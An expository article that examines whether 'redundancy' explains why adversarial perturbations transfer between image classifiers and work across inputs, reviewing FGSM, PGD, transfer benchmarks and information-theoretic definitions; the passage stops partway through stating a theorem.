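# Can redundancy explain why adversarial examples transfer between models and work across inputs?

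## Adversarial examples, transferability and universality

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true class is unchanged. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and shifted each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the image a gibbon with high confidence.

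Adversarial examples are hard to dismiss as quirks because they often aren't confined to one network or one image. A perturbation computed against one model tends to fool other models too (transferability), and some single perturbations fool a model on a large share of all images (universality). Experimenters found transferability before anyone had a theory of it. But two years before other researchers published the first universal perturbations, Goodfellow and colleagues had argued from their theory that perturbations carry over from one image to another. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018) later proposed in *One Bit Matters* that adversarial examples exploit redundancy, meaning information that a model uses beyond what its task needs. Whether redundancy can explain the two properties depends on exactly what they are and how strong they are, and neither is fully settled.

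### The definition and two attacks

Write $x$ for an input (for an image, the list of its pixel values), $y$ for its true class and $f(x)$ for the class that a model outputs. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of attacks, use the standard definition: $x'$ is an adversarial example for $f$ if

$$\|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon,\qquad f(x)=y,\qquad f(x')\neq y.$$

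The first condition is the norm bound. Most work on transfer uses the maximum norm, $\ell_\infty$, under which $\epsilon$ caps the change to any single pixel. The bound is also a proxy for a requirement missing from the formula, that the true class of $x'$ is still $y$. Researchers don't check this for each image, and the assumption becomes less safe as $\epsilon$ grows.

An attacker with full access to the model can find such an $x'$ by way of the loss $\mathcal L(f(x),y)$, the quantity that training pushes down and that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

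$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal L(f(x),y)\big).$$

The gradient describes the loss only close to $x$, so one big step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big\{x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\mathcal L(f(x_t),y)\big)\Big\},\qquad x_0=x,$$

where $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls the result back inside the norm bound whenever a step has left it. The transfer literature often calls this iterated FGSM or the "basic iterative method". Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, pass on the observation that it is equivalent to the maximum-norm version of PGD.

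### Transferability as a rate

Call the model on which the attacker computes the perturbation the source, $f$, and the model on which the attacker then tries it the target, $g$. For a set of inputs $X$, with $\delta_x$ the perturbation computed for $x$ on $f$, the transfer rate is

$$\mathrm{TR}(f\to g)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf 1\big[g(x+\delta_x)\neq y\big],$$

the share of the source's adversarial examples that the target gets wrong. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, use a close variant that counts the inputs on which the target's output changes. Either way, transferability belongs to an ordered pair of models together with an attack and a value of $\epsilon$. Swap source and target and the number can be quite different.

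How much the two models differ also matters. They may differ only in the random seed that set their starting weights, or in their training data, architecture, or type of learner (a neural network and a decision tree, for example). The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) ranks some of these cases from easy to hard, starting with the same architecture trained on different data, then a different architecture for the same task, then a different task. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) adds models trained on different datasets. An explanation can account for transfer in one of these cases but not in another. For instance, an explanation based on shared training data doesn't cover models with no training images in common, unless it also assumes that both training sets are samples from the same population.

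All this concerns untargeted transfer, where any wrong answer counts. In targeted transfer, the target model must output a wrong class that the attacker chose in advance, so with a thousand classes, only one of the 999 wrong answers counts.

### Universality, for one model and for many

A universal perturbation for a model $f$ is one fixed vector $v$, within the norm bound, that changes the output on a large share of inputs:

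$$\Pr_{x}\big[f(x+v)\neq f(x)\big]\ge 1-\kappa,\qquad \|v\|_p\le\epsilon,$$

with $\kappa$ some tolerated rate of failure. The left-hand side is the fooling rate. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, put the requirement as "all or most" inputs, so there is no agreed threshold. Akhtar and Mian warn against confusing this with transfer. Universality means that the perturbation does not depend on the image; transfer means that it does not depend on the model. One could imagine a perturbation that works on every image for a single network and on no other network, or perturbations that must be computed afresh for each image but then fool every network.

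A perturbation can be both transferable and universal. In that case, a single $v$ has a high probability of fooling a random model from some family on a random image. The first universal perturbations, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, already had this property to some degree, since they also worked on other networks.

"Universality" also has two other meanings, which are not used here. Researchers who study the insides of networks use it when separately trained networks end up with similar internal representations. Others, borrowing from physics, use it when the performance of many different models follows one scaling law. Similar representations might well be a cause of transfer, but neither meaning is a claim about a fixed perturbation.

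### The founding observations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and ran the first transfer tests, using the MNIST set of small handwritten digits. They split the 60,000 training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network, with the same shape as the first, on the other half. They then searched for the smallest perturbations that fooled each network on every test image. Examples made for the first network caused 26.2% errors on the second network and 5.9% on the third. Random noise of about the same size caused 2.4% errors on the third network.

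The effect across training sets was therefore real but small. When the group enlarged the perturbations from an average pixel deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the two rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the same strength still gave a rate under 3%. Enlarged perturbations made for the network trained on the other half of the data gave 27% on the first network. The claim that adversarial examples survive a complete change of training data thus rests mostly on perturbations well above the minimum needed to fool the source network.

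A raw error rate can overstate transfer. In another of their tables, a heavily regularised linear classifier got 21.1% of the examples made for a small sigmoid network wrong, but it had already got 21.2% of the unaltered images wrong.

Szegedy and colleagues speculated that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered densely through the input space. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that this makes transfer a mystery, since there is no reason for the pockets of two networks to coincide, and offered a linear explanation instead. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ and add a perturbation $\eta$:

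$$w^\top(x+\eta)=w^\top x+w^\top\eta.$$

When the maximum norm limits the change to each pixel to $\epsilon$, the perturbation that shifts the weighted sum most is $\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. If the input has $n$ dimensions and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the sum shifts by $\epsilon mn$. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. For a 784-pixel MNIST image with $\epsilon=0.25$, the shift is 196 times the average weight magnitude. Modern networks consist largely of linear or nearly linear parts, because these are easier to train, and the group argued that this makes them vulnerable in the same way.

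Explaining transfer then takes two further steps. First, in a linear model, a perturbation works if it points broadly along the gradient and is long enough, so adversarial examples fill wide regions rather than small pockets. Second, the paper hypothesizes that different networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task, whose weights are similar across training samples. Universality follows almost directly from this view, because the perturbation $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ does not depend on the input $x$. In a two-class linear model it does depend on the class, since the perturbation that causes 3s to be misclassified has to be reversed for 7s. The paper presents universality as a consequence of the theory and does not measure it.

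"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested whether transfer comes from linear behavior that models share. It used adversarial examples made on a deep "maxout" network to test two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only near particular points and so should be far from linear. When both the deep network and the shallow model erred, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Higher agreement for the linear model is what this explanation predicts. But the RBF network's agreement was also far above chance, given nine wrong digits to choose from, and it agreed with the softmax classifier almost as often (53.6%). The paper concluded that the RBF network itself had a strong linear component, which makes it a poor control.

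Papernot and colleagues tested a wider range of models, still on MNIST. They trained five copies each of a deep network, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, each copy on its own 10,000 images. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between copies of logistic regression, and at least 49% between deep networks. Transfer rates were lower between copies of the other three. Transfer between different kinds of learner varied widely. Depending on the source model, decision trees misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples, and the deep network between 0.82% and 38.27%. Part of this variation comes from the experimental design, because the attack on trees could not be scaled up to match the others and made perturbations about a tenth as large. Still, the deep network was easily fooled by examples made on other deep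 networks and mostly resisted those made on other kinds of learner, which is hard to explain if transfer follows from the task alone.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested transfer on a larger problem than MNIST: ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. It used five well-known networks and 100 images that all five classified correctly, which excludes errors the second network would have made anyway. Untargeted examples made on one network fooled another 61 to 95% of the time. When examples were made to produce a chosen class, the second network predicted that class only 0 to 4% of the time. Computing perturbations against four networks together raised targeted success on the fifth to between 11 and 46%, and untargeted success to at least 94%.

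These perturbations were large, with an average deviation of about 23 on the 0–255 pixel scale for the single-source attacks. Examples with an average deviation below 2 still fooled their source model but did not transfer well.

The same paper gave evidence against the linear explanation. At a given image, the gradients of the five networks were almost orthogonal, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer to perturbations that align with weights the models have in common. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) added further evidence by examining the straight line from a clean image to its FGSM counterpart. A piecewise linear network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each, so if the explanation were right, both ends of the line should lie in the same region. The ends lay in different regions, and the FGSM direction crossed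 more boundaries than a random direction did.

The idea that networks are close to linear along the attack seems hard to defend. The weaker idea, that a perturbation needs only some positive component along the target's gradient to transfer, is harder to reject. In a space of 150,000 dimensions, the cosine between the perturbation and that gradient can be close to zero and still be reliably positive. When Liu and colleagues plotted the decision regions around one image, moving a short way along one network's gradient made the other four misclassify the image too.

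### How researchers measure transfer now

Each of these groups chose its own data, norm and size of perturbation. The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues fixes them: 1,000 ImageNet-type images, a maximum change of 16/255 per pixel, ten steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones, and usually a single source, the convolutional network ResNet-50. The targets include transformers, an architecture that did not exist when the founding studies appeared, and five defences. Some of the untargeted success rates, in per cent:

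| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT (transformer) | Swin (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Iterated FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| OPS, which averages over many random transformations | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |

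Ten careful steps fool the source almost every time and transfer worse than one crude step. Wang, Ge and colleagues put this down to overfitting: the perturbation comes to rely on peculiarities of the source. (Their published averages hide some of it, since they count the source among the targets. Leave it out and iterated FGSM drops from 27.7% to 21.7%.)

The table seems more important for what it shows about transferability than for which attack wins. From ResNet-50 to ViT, with the same images and the same bound, the transfer rate is 7.5% or 90.6% depending on how the attacker computes the perturbation. A theory of transferability might therefore be about either of two claims. The first is that a typical adversarial perturbation for one model also fools another, which is mostly false for this pair. The second is that most images have perturbations that fool both models, and that an attacker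 can find them with access to only the first model, which is true at this bound.

Targeted examples made on a single network can often transfer, contrary to an early finding by Liu and colleagues that they almost never do. In the benchmark, an attack called L2T, which learns how to transform the image at each step, uses ResNet-50 alone and reaches the chosen class on 80.5% of images for VGG-16 and 41.5% for ViT. Liu and colleagues also reported near-perfect untargeted transfer from several sources between convolutional networks, but with four convolutional sources their averaging method fools ViT on 32.2% of images.

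The benchmark's success rate still has a baseline problem, because it counts every misclassification, including those the target would make on clean images. In the untargeted comparisons, almost every attack, weak or strong, scores about 40% or a little more against the adversarially trained target (a model whose training included adversarial examples). These scores look much more like the model's ordinary error rate than the effect of transfer.

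Researchers disagree about whether the usual protocol overstates or understates transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that it overstates transfer. With a perturbation bound of 16/255, the average transfer rate was 6.2% for PGD and up to 71.9% for attacks designed to transfer. The paper attributes this gap partly to the large bound and uses 4/255 as its main setting. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) argues that the protocol understates transfer because benchmarks use undefended source models. Letting the attacker pick a defended source multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 and by 2.15 on ImageNet. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) supports this view with tests across 32 pairs of models for each combination of training types, in which adversarially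 trained sources produced examples that transferred better.

This seems to conflict with an earlier result in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), where attacks transferred less easily between two PGD-trained networks than between two ordinary ones. The two results could both hold, because the earlier comparison makes both the source and the target more robust. A more robust target can lower the transfer rate even if the source's examples have become more transferable.

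### Was the evidence anecdotal, and what would a derivation have to deliver?

In their abstract, Wang, Friedland and colleagues complained that theory lagged behind and referred to "many anecdotal studies" of adversarial examples. This description is unfair to the experiments, since by 2018 the field had full source-by-target matrices, noise controls, disjoint training sets and an explanation with a test attached. The complaint is stronger if it means that the results could not be combined into a general account. One group's rates could not be compared with another's, the largest ImageNet study of the four used only 100 images, and no one could have used the theory of the time to predict 43% rather than 5.9%. In the benchmark eight years later, some newer attacks still failed to beat older ones under equal conditions.

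A derivation that improved on this would have to deliver four things:

- It should state the conditions under which the property holds: which models, what training data, what norm and bound, and whether the claim concerns typical perturbations or only the existence of shared ones.
- It should say where the property fails. Deep networks shrug off most examples from some other learners, and the 2017 survey reports a counter-example by Tramèr and colleagues which suggests that transfer may not be inherent to deep networks at all. An argument that makes transfer inevitable proves too much.
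- It should give a size, or at least a bound or an ordering. "Often" is compatible with both 6% and 90%.
- It should make a prediction whose outcome nobody knew when they made it. Transfer and universality were both on record by the end of 2016, so a later theory earns little by implying that they exist.

The linear explanation did fairly well by this standard. It specified its conditions (many dimensions and near-linear behaviour) and a kind of model that should resist adversarial examples. It included a formula for how far a unit's output moves, but none for a transfer rate. It also implied that the gradients of different models should line up, which nobody had checked on large networks. Liu and colleagues later checked this on ImageNet and found that the gradients did not line up.

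## Different meanings of redundancy

The linear explanation includes the conditions under which it should hold. The main condition for an explanation by redundancy is redundancy itself, but researchers use that word, or one close to it, for at least five things: information that the label doesn't need, features that a human wouldn't use, input dimensions in which the data don't vary, information repeated across a network's units, and surplus parameters. A change to the data can make a model more vulnerable by adding one kind of redundancy without changing another, and robustness may even require surplus parameters.

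### Surplus information about the label

The 2018 definition comes from information theory. The entropy of a random quantity $Z$ measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is:

$$H(Z)=-\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, three independent tosses have 3 bits, and a constant has none. The mutual information $I(Z;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z)$ is how much learning $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$, where $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the average entropy of $Y$ that remains once $Z$ is known.

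*One Bit Matters* divides a model into two parts, $f=g(T(\cdot))$. The feature extractor $T$ turns the input $X$ into a representation, and a simple decision function $g$, such as logistic regression, turns the representation into a class. $T(X)$ is a sufficient statistic for the label $Y$ if it loses no information about the label, so that $I(T(X);Y)=I(X;Y)$. The minimal sufficient statistic, $T_Y^{\min}(X)$, is the one with the lowest entropy. The redundancy of the representation is whatever it contains beyond that:

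$$R(T(X);Y)=H(T(X))-H(T_Y^{\min}(X)).$$

This can be called "label redundancy", because it depends entirely on how the label is defined. If each image has one definite class, the minimal sufficient statistic is the class. Its entropy is about 3.3 bits with ten equally common classes, and about 10 bits with a thousand. Everything else that a representation retains about a photograph of a dog, such as pose, colour or lighting, counts as redundancy. Almost any useful image model therefore has some redundancy, which limits how much one can learn from a theorem that adversarial examples require it.

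### The Boolean example

*One Bit Matters* illustrates the idea with a small network that takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs whether they are equal. A third bit, $x_3$, does not affect the answer. If all three bits are fair and independent, the raw input has 3 bits of entropy and the label has 1, since the first two bits match half the time. The label redundancy of the raw input is therefore 2 bits. Dropping $x_3$ removes only one of these. The other remains because the pair $(x_1,x_2)$ still distinguishes 00 from 11 and 01 from 10, and neither distinction affects the label.

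The paper's informal discussion isn't consistent with this. It treats $Y$ as the pair $(x_1,x_2)$, in which case dropping $x_3$ removes all the redundancy. Whether a noise-free input can be redundant therefore depends on the reading.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues tested how $x_3$ affects a working network by connecting it through two weights and trying all nine combinations of −1, 0 and 1. They counted each of the eight possible inputs that the network got wrong as an adversarial example. The network made no errors with both weights at zero, and four errors in each of the four settings with one non-zero weight. Of the four settings with two non-zero weights, one gave four errors and three gave six. They concluded that a network should suppress redundant inputs by keeping their weights close to zero.

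Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile with the set-up. When $x_3=0$, its weights contribute nothing, so a network that was correct without $x_3$ must still be correct on those four inputs. It should therefore make at most four errors, yet some settings have six, with no obvious explanation. The paper also suggests that results get worse as the "potential" of $x_3$ (how far it can shift the total activation) increases, but one of the settings with zero potential has six errors. These problems don't affect the zero-weight result.

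A network can also have redundancy without making errors. One standard version of the equality network has a hidden unit that switches on when at least one of the two bits is 1, and another that switches on when both are. Together they have three possible states, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so this representation has 1.5 bits of entropy and half a bit of label redundancy, yet the network is right on every input. The good setting differed from the eight bad ones in whether the output depended on $x_3$, which has as much to do with the weights that follow the redundant bit as with the bit itself.

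### Features that an oracle does not use

An earlier paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016), measured surplus against a different standard. It compared a learned classifier $f_1$ with an oracle $f_2$, the process that generates the true labels. The oracle is a human annotator for photographs, and for malicious PDF files it can be a sandbox, a virtual machine that opens the file and records what the file does.

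Both have the same two-part structure, $f_i=c_i\circ g_i$. The function $g_i$ maps an input to a feature space $X_i$ with a distance $d_i$, and $c_i$ makes a simple decision there. An adversarial example for $x$ is an $x'$ such that

$$f_1(x)\neq f_1(x'),\qquad d_2\big(g_2(x),g_2(x')\big)<\delta_2,\qquad f_2(x)=f_2(x').$$

This definition explicitly requires the true class to stay the same, whereas the usual norm bound is only a proxy for that requirement. It also measures the size of a change by its effect on the oracle's features. For example, an annotator deciding whether a digit is a 0 can ignore the background, so even a large change to the background may count as small.

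A classifier $f_1$ is "strong-robust" if, for almost all pairs of inputs that share a true class and lie within $\delta_2$ of each other in the oracle's feature space, it gives both inputs the same class with probability above $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small constant.

The main theorem assumes that $f_1$ is continuous almost everywhere: with probability 1, it gives the same class to two inputs that lie within $\delta_1$ of each other in its own feature space. The theorem then claims that $f_1$ is strong-robust if and only if, for all pairs,

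$$d_2\big(g_2(x),g_2(x')\big)<\delta_2\ \Rightarrow\ d_1\big(g_1(x),g_1(x')\big)<\delta_1.$$

In other words, inputs that are close for the oracle must also be close for the classifier. (The paper expresses this by saying that the classifier's topology is "finer" than the oracle's. By the definition in its own appendix it would be coarser, so the inequality is the safer statement.)

The result about unnecessary features is a corollary. Suppose that $f_1$ is continuous almost everywhere, that $X_1=\mathbb R^{n_1}$ and $X_2=\mathbb R^{n_2}$ with $n_1>n_2$, that $X_2$ is strictly contained in $X_1$, and that both distances are norms. Then $f_1$ is not strong-robust, however accurate it is, because an input can move any distance along an extra dimension without moving in the oracle's space. A classifier that uses exactly the oracle's features can be both accurate and robust, and one that uses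 only some of them is robust but can't be accurate.

The "if" half of the theorem is sounder than the "only if" half, on which the corollary rests. The proof of the "only if" half assumes that inputs far apart in the classifier's feature space get different classes, but continuity implies only that nearby inputs get the same class. One counter-example is Wang, Gao and Qi's own classifier that assigns every input to class 1, which they correctly call strong-robust. Adding an unnecessary feature to its feature space violates the distance condition, but its output still never changes. The Boolean network with zero weights on $x_3$ is a more useful classifier with the same property. So one unnecessary feature *can* destroy robustness if the decision function gives it enough weight and the attacker can move it far enough.

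The framework also implies that a continuous classifier is either robust for almost all inputs or not robust at all, but measured robustness comes in degrees. In the paper's own experiments, every hardening method helped, by amounts that varied by task.

The paper cites a practical example, an attack by Xu and colleagues on two PDF-malware classifiers. A genetic-programming search evaded both every time, which the paper attributes to superficial features, such as whether the file has a long comment section. A feature like that presumably helped on the training data. Similarly, the "unnecessary" second feature in the paper's main illustration correlates with the feature that the oracle uses, according to a footnote. "Unnecessary" therefore covers both features that carry no information about the class and features that carry information the classifier already has.

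### Input dimensions in which the data do not vary

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but three estimates in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) put the number of dimensions in which the images vary locally between about 13 and 38. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, the estimates range from 9 to about 32.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analyzed the simplest version of this gap. Their data lie in a linear subspace that leaves $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions unused. They train only the first layer of a two-layer network with $m$ hidden units. Each training step adds a combination of training inputs to a unit's weights. These inputs have no component outside the subspace, so the weights for the unused directions keep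 their random starting values. Those weights have no effect on ordinary data, which is zero in the unused directions, but they change the output when a perturbation moves the input in one of those directions.

If $k$ hidden units are active at a point, the gradient of the output in the unused directions has length at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2md}}$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$. A large gradient doesn't prove that a small perturbation will succeed, so a second theorem constructs one. For a point $x_0$ with output $N(x_0)$, its length is at most

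$$8\sqrt2\,|N(x_0)|\,\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac d\ell},$$

where $k'$ is the number of active units that push towards the other class. The theorem needs $\ell\ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which is very demanding. For 784-pixel images it allows at most three hidden units. The mechanism seems likely to be more general than the guarantee. Melamed and colleagues also show that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large ones, can make the network more robust in these directions, and their experiments suggest that this might extend to deeper networks.

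Haldar and colleagues object that this vulnerability comes from stopping early, because under their analysis the leftover weights shrink to zero if training runs to convergence. Their own model keeps the vulnerability at convergence by changing the data. Each input belongs to a cluster $r$, and the observed input is

$$\tilde x=Mx+\zeta^{(r)}+\omega.$$

Here $M$ places a signal $x$ with $d$ dimensions into a space with $D$ dimensions, $\zeta^{(r)}$ is a random shift shared by the whole cluster, and $\omega$ is noise. For a two-layer network trained to convergence, with nearly orthogonal cluster centres and bounded noise, there is with high probability a successful perturbation outside the signal's dimensions of size

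$$\|z_\perp\|_\infty=O\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{2\log(2g)}}{c\,g\,\tau}\right),\qquad g=D-d,$$

where $\tau$ is the scale of the shifts and $c$ is the fraction of clusters that carry the rarer label. With shifts as large as the assumptions allow, this bound goes to zero as the gap $g$ grows. The bound on the Euclidean length levels off instead.

All the inputs in a cluster share both a shift and a label, so the shift predicts the label. The extra dimensions in this theorem therefore repeat label information that the signal already contains, whereas those in Melamed and colleagues' analysis carry none. Together, the two analyses suggest that dimensions with no label information do harm only while training is incomplete, but that dimensions which repeat label information keep doing harm after that.

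In their experiments, Haldar and colleagues surrounded MNIST digits with a border of uniform grey pixels. In one version the border was three pixels wide, which raised the number of dimensions from 784 to 1,156. Networks trained with wider borders failed under smaller attacks, in both the Euclidean and the maximum norm. The border adds no entropy, so the label redundancy of the input stayed the same while vulnerability rose. But the theorem doesn't explain this result, because the border is identical for every digit, unlike the shifts in the theorem. The cause might be weights left over from initialization, since the networks in the main experiment trained for only ten epochs, or the networks may have used the grey pixels as extra constant terms.

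In another experiment, they trained networks to separate dogs from churches at three image sizes. The estimated intrinsic dimension barely changed as the number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, but the networks for larger images were easier to fool. This is weaker evidence because the attack had a fixed limit per pixel, which allowed a larger total change in larger images, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' formula for a weighted sum.

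### Information repeated across units

Redundancy can also exist inside the network. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, kept a random 20% of the 2,048 units in its last layer before the classifier, and trained a new linear classifier on those units for CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was within 5% of the full layer's. Different random selections did about equally well, so the information isn't concentrated in a few important units.

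Their measure is the fraction of units that one can discard at random while retaining a share $\delta$ of the full layer's performance:

$$DR=1-\frac{f_{\min}}{|g|},$$

with $|g|$ the number of units in the layer and $f_{\min}$ the smallest number of random units that reaches this level on average. For $\delta=0.9$, the ResNet-50 scores 0.90 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.20 on a set of flower images with 102 classes, so the same layer is highly redundant for one task and hardly redundant for another. The effect fades as the layer gets narrower. With only eight units in the layer, a classifier needed about 90% of them. Dropout and a penalty on correlated units, two training methods that one might expect to change how information spreads, made almost no difference.

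An adversarially trained ResNet-50 showed more diffused redundancy than the ordinary one. This doesn't necessarily contradict *One Bit Matters* (2018), which predicts that more robust models will have more succinct features, because diffused redundancy and label redundancy are almost unrelated. If a hundred units all carry the same bit, their joint entropy is still one bit, so perfect repetition adds nothing to label redundancy. A robust network could therefore hold less information in total and repeat it more often. For the same reason, counting dispensable units doesn't test the theory in *One Bit Matters*.

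### Surplus parameters

Modern networks have far more parameters than they need to fit their training data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) argue in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that much of this surplus is necessary for a smooth fit. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. A small constant means that small perturbations can't change the output much.

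Take $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions and a class of models with $p$ parameters. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The outputs depend smoothly on the parameters, whose size has a polynomial limit in $n$ and $d$.
- The labels contain some noise, with average variance $\sigma^2>0$.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian data and of uniform data on a sphere, among others: any function with a modest Lipschitz constant stays close to its average on nearly all inputs.

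Then, with high probability, every model in the class whose mean squared training error is at most $\sigma^2-\epsilon$ has

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \widetilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. With about $n$ parameters, enough merely to fit the data, the constant must grow like $\sqrt d$. To keep it fixed takes about $nd$ parameters.

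The proof is easiest to follow for random labels of +1 and −1. Isoperimetry makes it hard for one fixed smooth function to take both values often, so the probability that it fits all $n$ labels is at most about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$, where $L$ is its Lipschitz constant. For a class of $N$ functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most about $N$ times this, and a class with $p$ parameters behaves roughly as if $\log N$ were $p$. We can therefore expect some function in the class to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the bound.

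Bubeck and Sellke compare this law with experiments on adversarially trained MNIST networks, in which robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. If the effective dimension of MNIST is between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. They call the comparison highly speculative, and it requires treating the theorem's Euclidean smoothness as a stand-in for maximum-norm accuracy on new images. Their theorem is also about regression, but *The Price of Robustness* (2026) claims that stable classifiers need overparameterization too.

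The law gives a necessary but not sufficient condition, since many very large networks are easy to fool. It does mean that "remove redundancy" is poor advice if that means removing parameters. This is consistent with the 2018 definition, which concerns the information in a representation, because a network with a billion parameters can have a last layer that holds one bit.

### Irrelevant input and duplicate cues

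Two kinds of surplus input have kept turning up under one name. An irrelevant input carries no information about the label, whatever else one knows. A duplicate cue does predict the label, but adds little to what the rest of the input already says. If $Z$ is the part in question and $W$ is the rest of the input, a duplicate cue has

$$I(Z;Y)>0\quad\text{and}\quad I(Z;Y\mid W)\approx 0.$$

For an irrelevant input, both quantities are zero, and they stay zero if we replace $W$ with any selection of its parts. The condition has to cover combinations because of cases like the Boolean example, where $x_1$ alone gives no information about whether $x_1$ equals $x_2$ but is needed to determine it.

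*One Bit Matters* gives the pixel in the top left corner of a photograph as an example of redundant information, because nobody expects it to help identify an object in the centre. But the pixel could be redundant in several senses. If it varies at random, it is an irrelevant input like $x_3$, and a model that gives it weight will make mistakes on ordinary data, which training can correct. If it is black in every image, it has no entropy and contributes nothing to label redundancy, but training doesn't show the model how to respond when it changes. If photographs of aeroplanes tend to have blue corners, the pixel is a duplicate cue.

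Label redundancy can track this difference badly, as an example with backgrounds shows. Suppose two classes are equally common, an object's shape $S$ always reveals its class $Y$, and a two-valued background $B$ matches the class with some fixed frequency. Whatever that frequency is, specifying the label takes 1 bit, and the background adds no information about the class once we know the shape.

| How often the background matches the class | Information the background gives about the class | Label redundancy of shape and background together |
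|---|---|---|
| 50% (irrelevant input) | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 90% (duplicate cue) | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 100% (perfect duplicate) | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Label redundancy is highest when the data penalise any reliance on the background, and zero when a model could classify every training image correctly from the background alone. This is because entropy describes the data as they normally occur. An attacker can create combinations that never occur, such as one class's shape on the other class's background, and the data do not determine how a trained model responds to these. The constant corner pixel is a problem for the same reason.

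Duplicate cues can also help, and engineers add them deliberately to protect messages. In the simplest repetition code, the sender transmits a bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote. If noise flips each copy 10% of the time, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. Label redundancy rises from zero to 0.43 bits, because the three received bits also show which copy disagreed with the others. Here, more redundancy goes with fewer errors. The code also works against an attacker who can flip only one copy.

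That protection depends on how the receiver uses the copies. A receiver that looks only at the first copy, or accepts a 1 only when all three agree, can still fail after a single flip. It also depends on what the attacker can change. Suppose a model adds up $n$ copies of a cue, each equal to $+a$ for one class and $-a$ for the other. To reverse the sign of the sum, the attacker has to shift each copy by slightly more than $a$. The Euclidean norm of that perturbation is about $a\sqrt n$, so extra copies make the attack harder. Its maximum norm, the measure most transfer experiments use, is about $a$ however many copies there are.

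## The theorem that adversarial examples require redundancy

Extra copies of a cue can therefore help an attacker, hinder them or make no difference. But *One Bit Matters* proves in general that a model can have adversarial examples only if its features have some label redundancy.

The idea behind the theorem comes from communication theory. Wang, Friedland and colleagues picture an unknown pattern $Y$ that passes through a noisy channel and arrives as the input $X$. The learner must remove the noise, and an attacker succeeds by adding more irrelevant bits than the learner has learned to remove. If the features contained only the pattern, an attacker would have nothing to exploit. Theorem 1 is an attempt to prove this.

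### The statement

The theorem uses the division of a model into a feature extractor $T$ and a decision function $g$, so that $f(x)=g(T(x))$. It calls $x'$ an adversarial example if some $x$ from the ordinary data satisfies

$$f(x)\neq f(x'),\qquad \|x-x'\|\le\delta$$

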